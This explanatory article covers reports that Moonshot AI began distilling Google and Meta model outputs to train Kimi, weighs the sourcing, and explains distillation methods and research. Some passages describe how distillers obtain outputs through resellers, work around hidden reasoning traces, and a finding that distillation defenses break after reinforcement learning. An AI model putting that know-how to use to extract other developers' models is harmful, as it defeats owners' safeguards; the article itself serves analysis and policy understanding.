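# Moonshot AI's reported use of Google and Meta model outputs to train Kimi

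## Who is Moonshot AI, and what is distillation?

Moonshot AI is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops Kimi, a chatbot and a family of large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, reason and code). On 26 November 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot had begun to train on answers from Google and Meta models, citing a person familiar with the company. Researchers call this distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models, but the dispute over Kimi is about whether Moonshot has trained on the outputs of other companies' models without their consent.

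### The company

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023. Yang, the chief executive, had worked at Google Brain, an AI research group, and at Meta. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album.

Moonshot's main backers are Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology groups. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud computing business, led a $1 billion funding round in February 2024 that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion, and took a stake of about 36%. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, invested that August. By the end of July 2026, a further round had valued the company at $35 billion, and it had roughly 300 employees. Accounts differ on whether its annualised revenue in April 2026 was $200 million or $300 million.

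Moonshot launched the Kimi chatbot in October 2023, and users first knew it for its ability to take in long documents. The company has since expanded its range, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists subscriptions for individuals and businesses, a product called Kimi Work, a programming assistant called Kimi Code, and an API, the paid interface through which software sends prompts to a company's model and receives answers. A travel website, for example, might use an API to pass its customers' questions to Kimi and display the replies. Companies charge for API use by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received for its newest model, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

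### The Kimi models

Moonshot also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run under a licence. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces good answers, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them. Kimi K2.5 is one example, and Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its Composer 2 model on top of it. Claude is closed, which means customers can send it prompts but cannot download it.

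Four releases mark the main line of development.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Downloadable |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | About 1 trillion | About 32 billion | Downloadable |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Downloadable since 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Downloadable since 4 November 2026 |

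The two columns of sizes differ because all four are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many specialised sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. This makes a very large model cheaper to run. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the first of the four, puts the training data at 15.5 trillion tokens of text. K2.5 added a component for images and video, and the ability to direct up to 100 copies of itself on parts of one task.

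Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model anyone had released when Moonshot posted its weights, as Feng reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026). Moonshot did not disclose which chips it used to train the model. K3 can take in a million tokens at once, or around 1,500 pages. Although K3's weights are public, its licence requires a business that earns more than $20 million a year by selling access to the model to sign an agreement with Moonshot and share up to 30% of that revenue.

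K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3 because it is K3 with further training. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, it learns to do useful work, partly from examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and an automatic score rewards successful attempts. Moonshot AI attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's current flagship, and the company plans a successor, Kimi K4.

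TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the files are on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Few people can use them at home. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, pointed out that the files take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte, far more than the memory of a consumer graphics card. Most people instead use Kimi through Moonshot's own services or a company that hosts the model.

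### How Kimi compares with American models

K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on the main independent ranking, but well behind the best American models. The ranking, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. On 27 October, K3.1 Pro scored 46. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the best models whose weights were already public scored 32.

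The distance has grown since then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts it first with 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On 4 December EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still had K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47. That leaves Kimi 18 or 19 points short of first place. (The article itself gives a gap of 11 to 12 points, which fits the October leader and not the present one.)

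Readers may also see K3.1 Pro's launch score of 55 on the previous version of the same index, which put it only three points behind Opus 5.5. Within a week of the launch, Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests, and the gap grew to twelve points. Most of the new index uses questions or answers that the test-makers keep private, so developers cannot prepare a model for them. It also includes more scientific work, where Kimi is weak. On one set of research tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 34%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

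Amazon (2026) found a similar split when it launched Ergo, an open-weight model. K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 77.9% to 71.3% on DeepSWE, a widely used coding benchmark, but lost by 58.6% to 85.3% on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of training. Amazon was promoting Ergo, which beat Kimi on those private tasks, so its choice of test was hardly neutral. But two testers with different materials got the same result, so private tests are probably a safer way to judge Kimi than the familiar public ones.

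K3.1 Pro still has real strengths. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on practical jobs done by typing commands into a computer, Artificial Analysis measured it at 67%, the highest score of any model it had tested by late October and slightly above the 65.7% that Moonshot had published. Agent Arena ranks models by signs of success and failure in real users' sessions, such as thanks, complaints and commands that return errors. 问舟 reported that K3.1 Pro ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models after more than 17,500 sessions.

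### What distillation means

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a company might ask a large model 100,000 questions about tax law, then train a small model to give similar answers. The student can end up much better at tax law than it would have become from raw text alone, and it costs less to run than its teacher.

The company in this example needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights, and anyone can pay for answers through an API. Distillation therefore starts from text that the model wrote, whereas building on an open-weight model, as Cursor did with K2.5, starts from a copy of the model itself.

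Companies that complain of distillation count exchanges, each consisting of one prompt and the answer it returns. For example, Willison, a programmer who tries the same request on every new model, used Moonshot's API to ask K3.1 Pro for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. His request and the resulting drawing make up one exchange. The counts can run to millions, but collecting that many is inexpensive. At Moonshot's price of $10 per million tokens received, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost about twice that. Both figures exclude the cost of the prompts and any reasoning.

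Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the working they write before the final answer. For example, a model asked whether 91 is a prime number might write in its trace that 91 is 7 times 13, and then answer "no". The trace can be more useful to a student model than the answer, because it contains the steps as well as the result. Moonshot's API returns the trace, and Willison saved it to a separate file. Many American companies hide the trace or show only a summary.

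Distillation is not disreputable in itself. Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, by distilling its larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and Meta used a very large unreleased model as the teacher for its Llama 4 models in 2025. Some owners also let outsiders distil their models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that expressly allows people to train other models on its outputs.

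Distillation becomes contentious when the owner of the teacher model forbids it. This is unauthorised distillation, which American companies and government agencies prefer to call "adversarial distillation". The training can be identical in authorised and unauthorised distillation. The two differ in who owns the teacher, what terms the owner set, and how the student's developer obtained the teacher's answers. A model's skill therefore does not show whether its developer had permission, and neither does the fact that it learned from another model.

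### The other companies

Five more companies appear repeatedly in the dispute. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Both companies are in San Francisco, and both sell access to their leading models but keep the weights private.

Google develops the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and office software. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now develops the Muse family, which includes closed models and an open-weight one, Muse Spark Open. Meta's budget model, Muse Ember, scores 36 on the index on which K3.1 Pro scores 46, but it is a poor guide to the performance of Meta's best models.

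Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing competitor of Moonshot that publishes the open-weight GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. The American computing rules that could delay Moonshot's next model could also delay Z.ai's.

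## What did the November 2026 reports say, and on what evidence?

The claim that Moonshot has begun training on answers from Google and Meta models comes from one person, who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Other publications repeated it within days but had no source besides Reuters. Separate reporting in early December gave some support to the claim about Google. The Reuters story also reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai, on uneven evidence. For example, two people described Z.ai's delay, but only one of them blamed safeguards against distillation.

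### How the story spread

The first report was *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, published on 25 November by The Information, a subscription site that covers technology companies. It said that the US government and American AI companies were both clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long used. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, The Information also reported that chips abroad from Nvidia, the American chipmaker, were crucial to Moonshot's development of Kimi K3.

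Reuters published its own story on 26 November, which The Business Times in Singapore reprinted as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article is about delays. It opens with Z.ai's late model and the risk of longer gaps between Moonshot's releases, details that Reuters presented as new, and mentions the switch to Google and Meta further down.

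The Next Web, a technology news site, put that point in its headline the same day. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) credited Reuters throughout, both for the switch and for the possible delay to Kimi K4. TechRepublic, a site for IT workers, followed on 30 November with *Moonshot AI Reportedly Uses Google and Meta Outputs* (Abdullahi, 2026), which attributed the switch to a person who had spoken to Reuters. The article's summary added that US chip rules could delay the next Kimi model, as Reuters had reported four days earlier.

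Other retellings emphasised different details. *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), led with the reported switch to Google and Meta models and called the story a Reuters exclusive. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) left out Google and Meta. It added, without giving a source for either claim, that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that DeepSeek researchers expected their lag of three to six months behind the best American models to grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely.

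Cornelißen worked from an article by heise, a German technology site, which had drawn on Reuters and The Information. Cornelißen's readers are therefore three steps from the people who spoke to Reuters, though Cornelißen warns them that all the claims come from insiders. Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, cites Dataconomy, another technology site, for the claim that Moonshot switched, and does not mention Reuters. Faisal offers no new informant, although a reader who saw the claim both there and in The Next Web might think that two outlets had confirmed it independently.

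### Who said what

The claims in the Reuters story have different numbers of people behind them.

| Claim | People behind it at Reuters | Wording elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot is distilling Google and Meta models | One person familiar with Moonshot | Constantin: "begun distilling". Abdullahi: "uses outputs" in the summary, "started distilling" in the text |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to distil, and Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes | Apparently the same person | Constantin: "harder to copy". Abdullahi: "harder to collect" |
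| Safeguards slowed Moonshot's work | Apparently the same person | Constantin: "slowed its work" |
| Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and did not | Two people | Constantin: "fallen behind" |
| Safeguards were partly to blame for Z.ai's delay | One of those two | Constantin: "partly to blame" |
| US computing rules could push GLM-5.5 into early 2027 or later | One of those two | Cornelißen: first quarter of 2027 or later |
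| The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more without overseas computing | "People familiar with the matter", number not given | Constantin: "six months to a year or more" |
| Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 | No separate source given | Abdullahi: chip rules "could delay" the next Kimi model |

The first three claims are parts of one account, so they cannot confirm one another. The second has some outside support. 自由時報 noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published figures showing steep falls in what distillers could obtain. But those figures were public, so an outsider could have guessed the same explanation for Moonshot's behaviour.

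The claim about Z.ai's delay is the best supported, although it concerns a different company. 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology site, appeared four days before the Reuters story. It gave December as the expected date for GLM-5.5 and the following week for a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on Monday 23 November. The December date agrees with the year-end target that Reuters' informant described, but it does not confirm that Z.ai had first aimed for November.

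The cause of the delay is less certain than the delay itself. 快科技 described funding and a shortage of computing power as the two pressures on Chinese developers, so the claim that safeguards played a part at Z.ai still depends on one of Reuters' two informants.

The mid-2027 estimate for Kimi K4 assumes that Moonshot loses all of its overseas computing. The date may simply be extrapolated from earlier releases. Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so another six-month gap would put K4 in January 2027, and a twelve-month gap would put it in July 2027. Mid-2027 is therefore an estimate for a bad case and may not come from Moonshot's plans. It is also unclear how many people gave the estimate, because Reuters' opening sentence attributes both Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's longer gap to "people familiar with the matter", which could mean two people on Z.ai and only one on Moonshot.

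The main claim is that Moonshot has "begun distilling", but it may have done very little of it. It could, for example, have collected a first batch of Gemini answers and trained a small test model on them. TechRepublic's headline is not evidence that the work had gone further. It says Moonshot "uses" the outputs, which suggests a settled practice, but in the article itself Abdullahi writes "started", in line with The Next Web.

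### What the reports leave open

Reuters did not identify the Google or Meta models involved, as 自由時報 pointed out. The informant mentioned the companies' latest releases, but this narrows the possibilities only a little. The omission matters most for Meta, because only some of its models are closed. To distil a closed model, Moonshot would need to use a service whose operator could notice and block the traffic. But Moonshot could download the open-weight Muse Spark Open and run it on its own machines, and Meta would have no record of the prompts.

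The reports also include no count of exchanges. A few thousand answers would be enough to test whether Gemini's outputs were useful for training, while a large training run could take millions. Constantin recalled that in September Anthropic had tied more than 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot. Without a comparable figure for Google or Meta, the November claim could describe anything from an experiment to Moonshot's main source of training data.

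Reuters also did not explain how Moonshot obtained the answers. Google does not offer its models in mainland China, according to Faisal, so a Beijing company would probably need an account abroad or a reseller. Faisal reports that the international version of a marketplace run by Baidu, the Chinese search company, removed 18 Gemini models by the end of November, and that Google had indicated the listings were unauthorised. The reporting does not connect Moonshot with that marketplace.

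It is not clear which Kimi model would benefit, so the November story does not show that the Kimi available today learned from Google or Meta models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, a month before Reuters reported that the switch had begun. The Google and Meta outputs could be for K4, another update to K3 or an experiment that never reaches customers. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), published on 29 October, relayed a report that K3.1 Pro had benefited from distilling an OpenAI model.

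### What one anonymous source can establish

Reuters' journalists know who their anonymous informant is, so they could ask how the person knew about the switch and judge whether someone in that position would know. They also put the claim to the companies, which gave each a chance to correct it. The story contains other details that an outsider would be unlikely to have. Constantin repeats two of them, that Moonshot had stepped up its efforts to rent computing in Europe and that it planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. It is reasonable to believe that somebody close to Moonshot told Reuters about a switch to Google and Meta models.

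That person could still be wrong or only partly informed. "Familiar with Moonshot" could describe an engineer who prepared the training data and would know how many answers Moonshot had collected and whether they helped, or an investor who heard about it in a meeting and might know only that managers had discussed the idea. Someone with a stake in Moonshot might also prefer to blame slow progress on American safeguards rather than on the company's own work. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out without knowing who spoke.

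Nine days earlier, Reuters had published an investigation into how Chinese organisations train on the output of American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of that investigation, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Readers can look up a patent or a paper and dispute Reuters' reading of it, which they cannot do with a private conversation. The review makes the Moonshot claim less surprising because it shows that the practice is common. But papers and patents usually appear months after the work they describe, so they are a poor way to check a switch that had only just begun.

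### The companies' responses and the December follow-up

Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters, as both Constantin and Abdullahi noted. That is neither an admission nor a denial. Google and Meta might not have known whether Moonshot had used their models' outputs, because a company that receives millions of prompts a day cannot always tell which of them come from a competitor, especially if they come through a reseller. Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about its delay, according to The Business Times.

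A week after the Reuters story, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's latest Gemini models, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, adds that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to two people familiar with its internal discussions. The aggregator labels the story a rumour because it comes from one credible outlet with unnamed sources.

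Faisal, covering the same story, reported that DeepMind was alarmed by a sharp rise in unusual demand for two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. The pattern of prompts closely matched distillation by Chinese companies. The gains from distilling Gemini had so far been limited, so switching to it may not have made up for what Chinese developers lost when OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards.

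The Information's report adds independent support for the Reuters claim. Reuters' informant knew Moonshot, whereas two of The Information's knew Google, and people in such different positions are less likely to be repeating the same rumour. Both outlets also gave the same reason for the change. But according to Faisal, nobody had named the Chinese companies involved and Google had not commented publicly, so the suspicious accounts could belong to Moonshot's competitors. Moonshot has probably turned to Google's models, since the Reuters informant's account and Google's own traffic both suggest it, but the claim that it uses Meta's models still relies on one person.

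## How does a model learn from another model's outputs?

A student model learns from a teacher model's outputs much as it learns from any other text. It predicts the next token, and a training program compares that prediction with what the teacher produced and adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer. The details depend on how much of the teacher's output the developer can see. Google, for example, can record every probability that Gemini calculates while writing a sentence, but an API customer usually gets only the sentence.

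### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token, usually with some randomness. Classic distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce all of another model's probabilities.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave the method its name and usual form. They worked with programs that classify images and sounds. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than the probability of "carrot". The correct label, "BMW", doesn't include this information. A student model that learns from the probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

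Many of these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature, T. If the model's score for option i is zᵢ, the probability of that option is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature makes them more even. For example, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become about 52%, 28% and 20% at a temperature of 2. The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and uses a temperature of 1 after training.

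The training program then needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities, q, are from the teacher's, p. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives this loss:

L = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and large when the student gives little probability to something the teacher favours. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the adjustments to the student by roughly that amount. The 2015 paper uses a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity the student cannot change. Where the researchers knew the correct answer, they got better results by adding a smaller term that rewarded it.

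Researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training pictures. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its bias against that answer. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for pictures of other digits showed how much each picture looked like a 3.

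### Training on text alone

Most outsiders cannot use this loss, because they do not have the probabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, notes that unauthorised distillers often have access only to the teacher's outputs. They can still train the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is:

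L = − Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability that the student assigns to the next token in the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. When developers train with this loss after pretraining, they call it supervised fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) tests both approaches on language models, using this loss to train on the teacher's written answers and the KL divergence to train on its probabilities.

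A small example shows what the outsider loses. Suppose that a vocabulary has only three words and the prompt is "Tomorrow will be". The teacher gives 70% to "sunny", 20% to "cloudy" and 10% to "wet". The untrained student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can calculate the KL divergence at a temperature of 1:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.20

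Training can bring this down to zero with a single prompt. An API customer who sends the same prompt gets one word, most likely "sunny". The student's loss on that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and it reaches zero only if the student gives "sunny" a probability of 100%. The student would then be more certain than its teacher and would have learned nothing about "cloudy" or "wet".

Asking the teacher model the same question again recovers the missing information. The student model fits a set of answers best when the probability it gives each word equals that word's share of the answers, as in these illustrative samples.

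| Answers collected | Sunny, cloudy, wet | Student's best fit | KL divergence from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | Infinite |
| 10 | 8, 1, 1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 690, 208, 102 | 69.0%, 20.8%, 10.2% | 0.0002 |

The divergence is infinite after one answer because the student gives zero probability to words that the teacher sometimes uses. It may still be infinite after ten answers, since there is a 35% chance that none of them contains "wet". The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers. For "sunny", it is about 14 percentage points after 10 answers and 1.4 points after 1,000.

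With unlimited answers, the two methods produce the same student. The untrained student's average loss on the sampled words would settle at about 1.00. Of this, 0.80 comes from the teacher's randomness, which training cannot remove, and the other 0.20 is the KL divergence calculated above.

A student model can combine evidence from similar contexts, so developers do not need to ask each question a thousand times. For example, a thousand different weather forecasts would teach it roughly how often to write "cloudy". This helps because a real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens and most of the contexts in a long answer occur only once. Sampling also loses very little information when the teacher is almost certain of the next token.

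*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), which looks at a stage between pretraining and post-training, found that teachers' probabilities tend to be concentrated on one continuation in step-by-step reasoning and more spread out over factual details. The paper therefore proposes applying the teacher's probabilities only at the tokens where the teacher is most certain. The finding also suggests that, for an API customer, plain text is a better substitute for the probabilities in mathematics and programming than in names and dates.

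The restriction doesn't apply to an open-weight teacher such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, because its users can record all of its probabilities. A student with a different vocabulary would still need some way to match up the tokens. Nobody has reported that Moonshot used these probabilities.

### What different outputs teach

A final answer gives the student model only the teacher's conclusion. This may be enough for simple jobs, such as sorting customer emails into complaints and orders. It is less useful for hard problems, because the student has to work out how the teacher reached that conclusion. A yes-or-no answer, for example, gives the student only one word to learn from, which it could have got right by chance.

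The student learns from a reasoning trace by predicting each step from the ones before it, so it can reuse the method on other problems. According to *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, training on traces can reduce the number of examples a student needs. But the trace has to be the reasoning that led to the answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which explanations that a model wrote after seeing the answer made the student's reasoning worse, even though the answer was correct.

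A student model learns to act from records of a teacher model using tools. Such a record might contain a web page, the teacher's written reasoning about it, the button the teacher clicked and the page that opened next. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, as the student. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on working copies of websites, when its training data included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6% when it didn't.

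Training on shortened reasoning gave worse results than training on no reasoning. When the researchers cut each passage to 500 characters, the student's score fell to 31.0%, and at 250 characters it fell to 26.8%, probably because the student had learned to stop reasoning partway through. When the researchers set Gemini to think for longer, its visible reasoning did not get any longer, so the extra thinking was of little use to the student, which scored only 24.4%.

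A teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and reinforcement learning can use those grades as scores. The student attempts each problem several times. DeepSeek, for example, sampled 16 attempts at each question when it trained R1. If four of them pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each pass +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

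Grading lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which may be different from the teacher's. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that a strong grader is useful when work is hard to check. A simple program can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any of its features. The report also describes using a strong model to remove errors and duplicates from training data. A student can therefore benefit from a teacher without training on text the teacher wrote.

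### How much students have gained

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a clear test of distillation from text. DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. The smaller models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on them.

The smallest student solved 28.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, on the first attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%, but it was not a reasoning model, so the comparison favors the student. A better comparison is between two Qwen models of 32 billion parameters. The one DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, solved 47.0%, while the distilled one solved 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

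The distilled model scored 17 percentage points higher in programming (57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench) but only seven points higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (62.1% against 55.0%). The science questions depend more on knowledge, so this fits the finding that distillation helps reasoning more than recall.

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is an efficient way to improve small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning. Moonshot's situation is closer to the second case. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1, so the large gains of a 32-billion-parameter student model are a poor basis for estimating how much K3 could gain.

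OpenAI more recently tested how much students gain from exact reasoning traces. It described the experiment in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the design and scores in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student, one on the summaries of reasoning that customers see and the other on the full traces. It tested both copies before and after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens.

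| Cybersecurity test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Exact traces gave better results than summaries in all four comparisons, and webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports the same overall result. But reinforcement learning made a larger difference than the type of trace. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, while exact traces added eight to twelve.

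The advantage also reversed when the students had only about 16,000 tokens to work with. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other scored 13.6%, as 日本時事新聞 noted. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that hiding traces works, and it tested only one student model. In contrast, independent researchers Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that approximate traces can improve a student as much as exact ones after further reinforcement learning. Neither result means that a student learns nothing from summaries, but the two are hard to reconcile without testing both methods on the same students, so the value of an exact trace is still uncertain.

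### Changing or mixing teachers

Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta models could affect how much Kimi learns, because experiments suggest that a student model does not learn equally well from every strong teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that neither a teacher's size nor its test scores reliably predicted how much a student improved. Models with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters were often worse teachers than the much smaller QwQ-32B. Reasoning traces from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, often produced weaker students, perhaps because the style of reasoning was unfamiliar to them.

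One way to measure familiarity is to have each teacher rephrase the same questions and see how well the student predicts the wording. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that the teachers whose phrasing the student predicted best also trained it best. This check requires no training or full reasoning traces, so a developer could use it to compare Gemini with Claude before collecting much data from either.

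A correct solution can also be too hard for a student model to follow. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests this by showing the student part of a correct solution and asking it to finish. If the student usually fails, it cannot use the steps it has seen, and copying them may teach it little. Very short reasoning can cause the same problem. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), in which the teacher evaluates the student's own attempts, compared two teachers with almost the same accuracy. The researchers had encouraged one to reason more briefly, and the two teachers produced noticeably different students.

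A stronger teacher can still be the better choice. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the mismatch between strong teachers and weak students does not always matter in practice. A strong teacher solves more problems and so supplies more correct examples, which can outweigh the mismatch. The paper advises developers to check that distillation helps at all, and then to choose the better-performing teacher if the candidates differ substantially. This is compatible with the other findings, since familiarity would mainly matter when choosing between teachers of similar strength.

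Developers can also combine teachers, but mixing their traces may cause problems. According to *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026), each teacher's traces have a recognisable style of reasoning, and a mismatch can disrupt how the student learns long chains of steps. The best teacher can also change as the student improves. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) tries to avoid clashing traces by having several teachers jointly solve each of 817 mathematics problems, one step at a time.

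Most of these experiments used students with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is much larger, so it should have less trouble learning from a strong teacher. An unfamiliar style could still be a problem if earlier Kimi models had learned mainly from Claude or GPT. That might help explain why distilling Gemini had reportedly produced limited gains by early December, but nobody has published a test of this.

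### How much text 23 million exchanges contain

Anthropic has tied 23 million Claude exchanges to Moonshot. How much training data they could provide depends on their length, since each could be a one-line question or part of a long programming session. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that an earlier set of 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. That works out to about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

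The table uses Lambert's upper figure and two lower ones, 1,000 and 8,000 tokens per example. The 1,000 figure assumes short answers. The 8,000 figure comes from R1, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. The research group Epoch AI put that data at 6.4 billion tokens in total. The comparison with pretraining uses Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per exchange | Total for 23 million | Share of Kimi K2's pretraining data | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
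|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 billion | 0.15% | 3.6 times |
| 8,000 | 184 billion | 1.2% | 29 times |
| 25,000 | 575 billion | 3.7% | 90 times |

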